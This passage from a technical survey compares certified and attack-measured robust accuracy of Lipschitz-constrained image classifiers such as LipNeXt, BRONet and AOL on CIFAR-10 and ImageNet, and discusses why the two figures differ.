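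*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the second approach. It replaces convolutions, which take a lot of computation to constrain, with shifts of some channels by one pixel, which also preserve length. Its loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), comes from earlier work on certified networks. The table compares its results with those of BRONet, a 2025 network, and AOL, a 2022 method. All percentages after the clean accuracy are certified accuracies.

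| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

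LipNeXt led the deterministic methods in this comparison at 36/255, though later work in 2026 may have overtaken it. Among methods trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy, because it aims at a larger radius. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Training on images from a generative model allowed further growth. BRONet also gained 7 to 12 points from such images, far more than the gap between it and LipNeXt.

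Certified networks lose much more accuracy on ImageNet. A LipNeXt network with two billion weights classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, while the ordinary ResNet-50 in Yan and colleagues' experiments classified 76% of clean images correctly. Certifying an l2 radius of 1 reduced LipNeXt's figures to 41.0% and 22.4%. Attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

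### The gap between proof and attack

A fair measurement of the gap requires both figures from the same network. At 36/255, the GloRo network had an accuracy of 69.2% under PGD and a certified accuracy of 58.4%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, which are 10.8 points apart. A stronger attack might lower the first figure, and a tighter bound on L might raise the second.

The gap is wider between the best networks of each kind. The best l2 network in the RobustBench tables cited earlier kept 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5. LipNeXt certified at most 55.8% at 0.42 and cannot have certified more at 0.5, so the gap is at least 29 points. Extra data does not explain all of it. Without generated images, the best certified figure at 0.42 is AOL's 49.0%, whereas MMA training with a cap of 1, also without extra data, reached 66% under attack at 0.5. Smoothing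 narrows the gap if a probabilistic guarantee is enough, since MACER certified 59% at 0.5 in 2020.

These networks differ in more than their method of evaluation, so the gap does not measure how loose the certificates are. Part of the gap may be a real difference in robustness, because a network that must keep L at 1 may have smaller margins than one that can be steep where no image lies. Running AutoAttack on the LipNeXt networks would help separate this effect from looseness in the certificates. If accuracy under attack were close to certified accuracy, the certificates would be nearly tight and the remaining gap would be due to the constraint.
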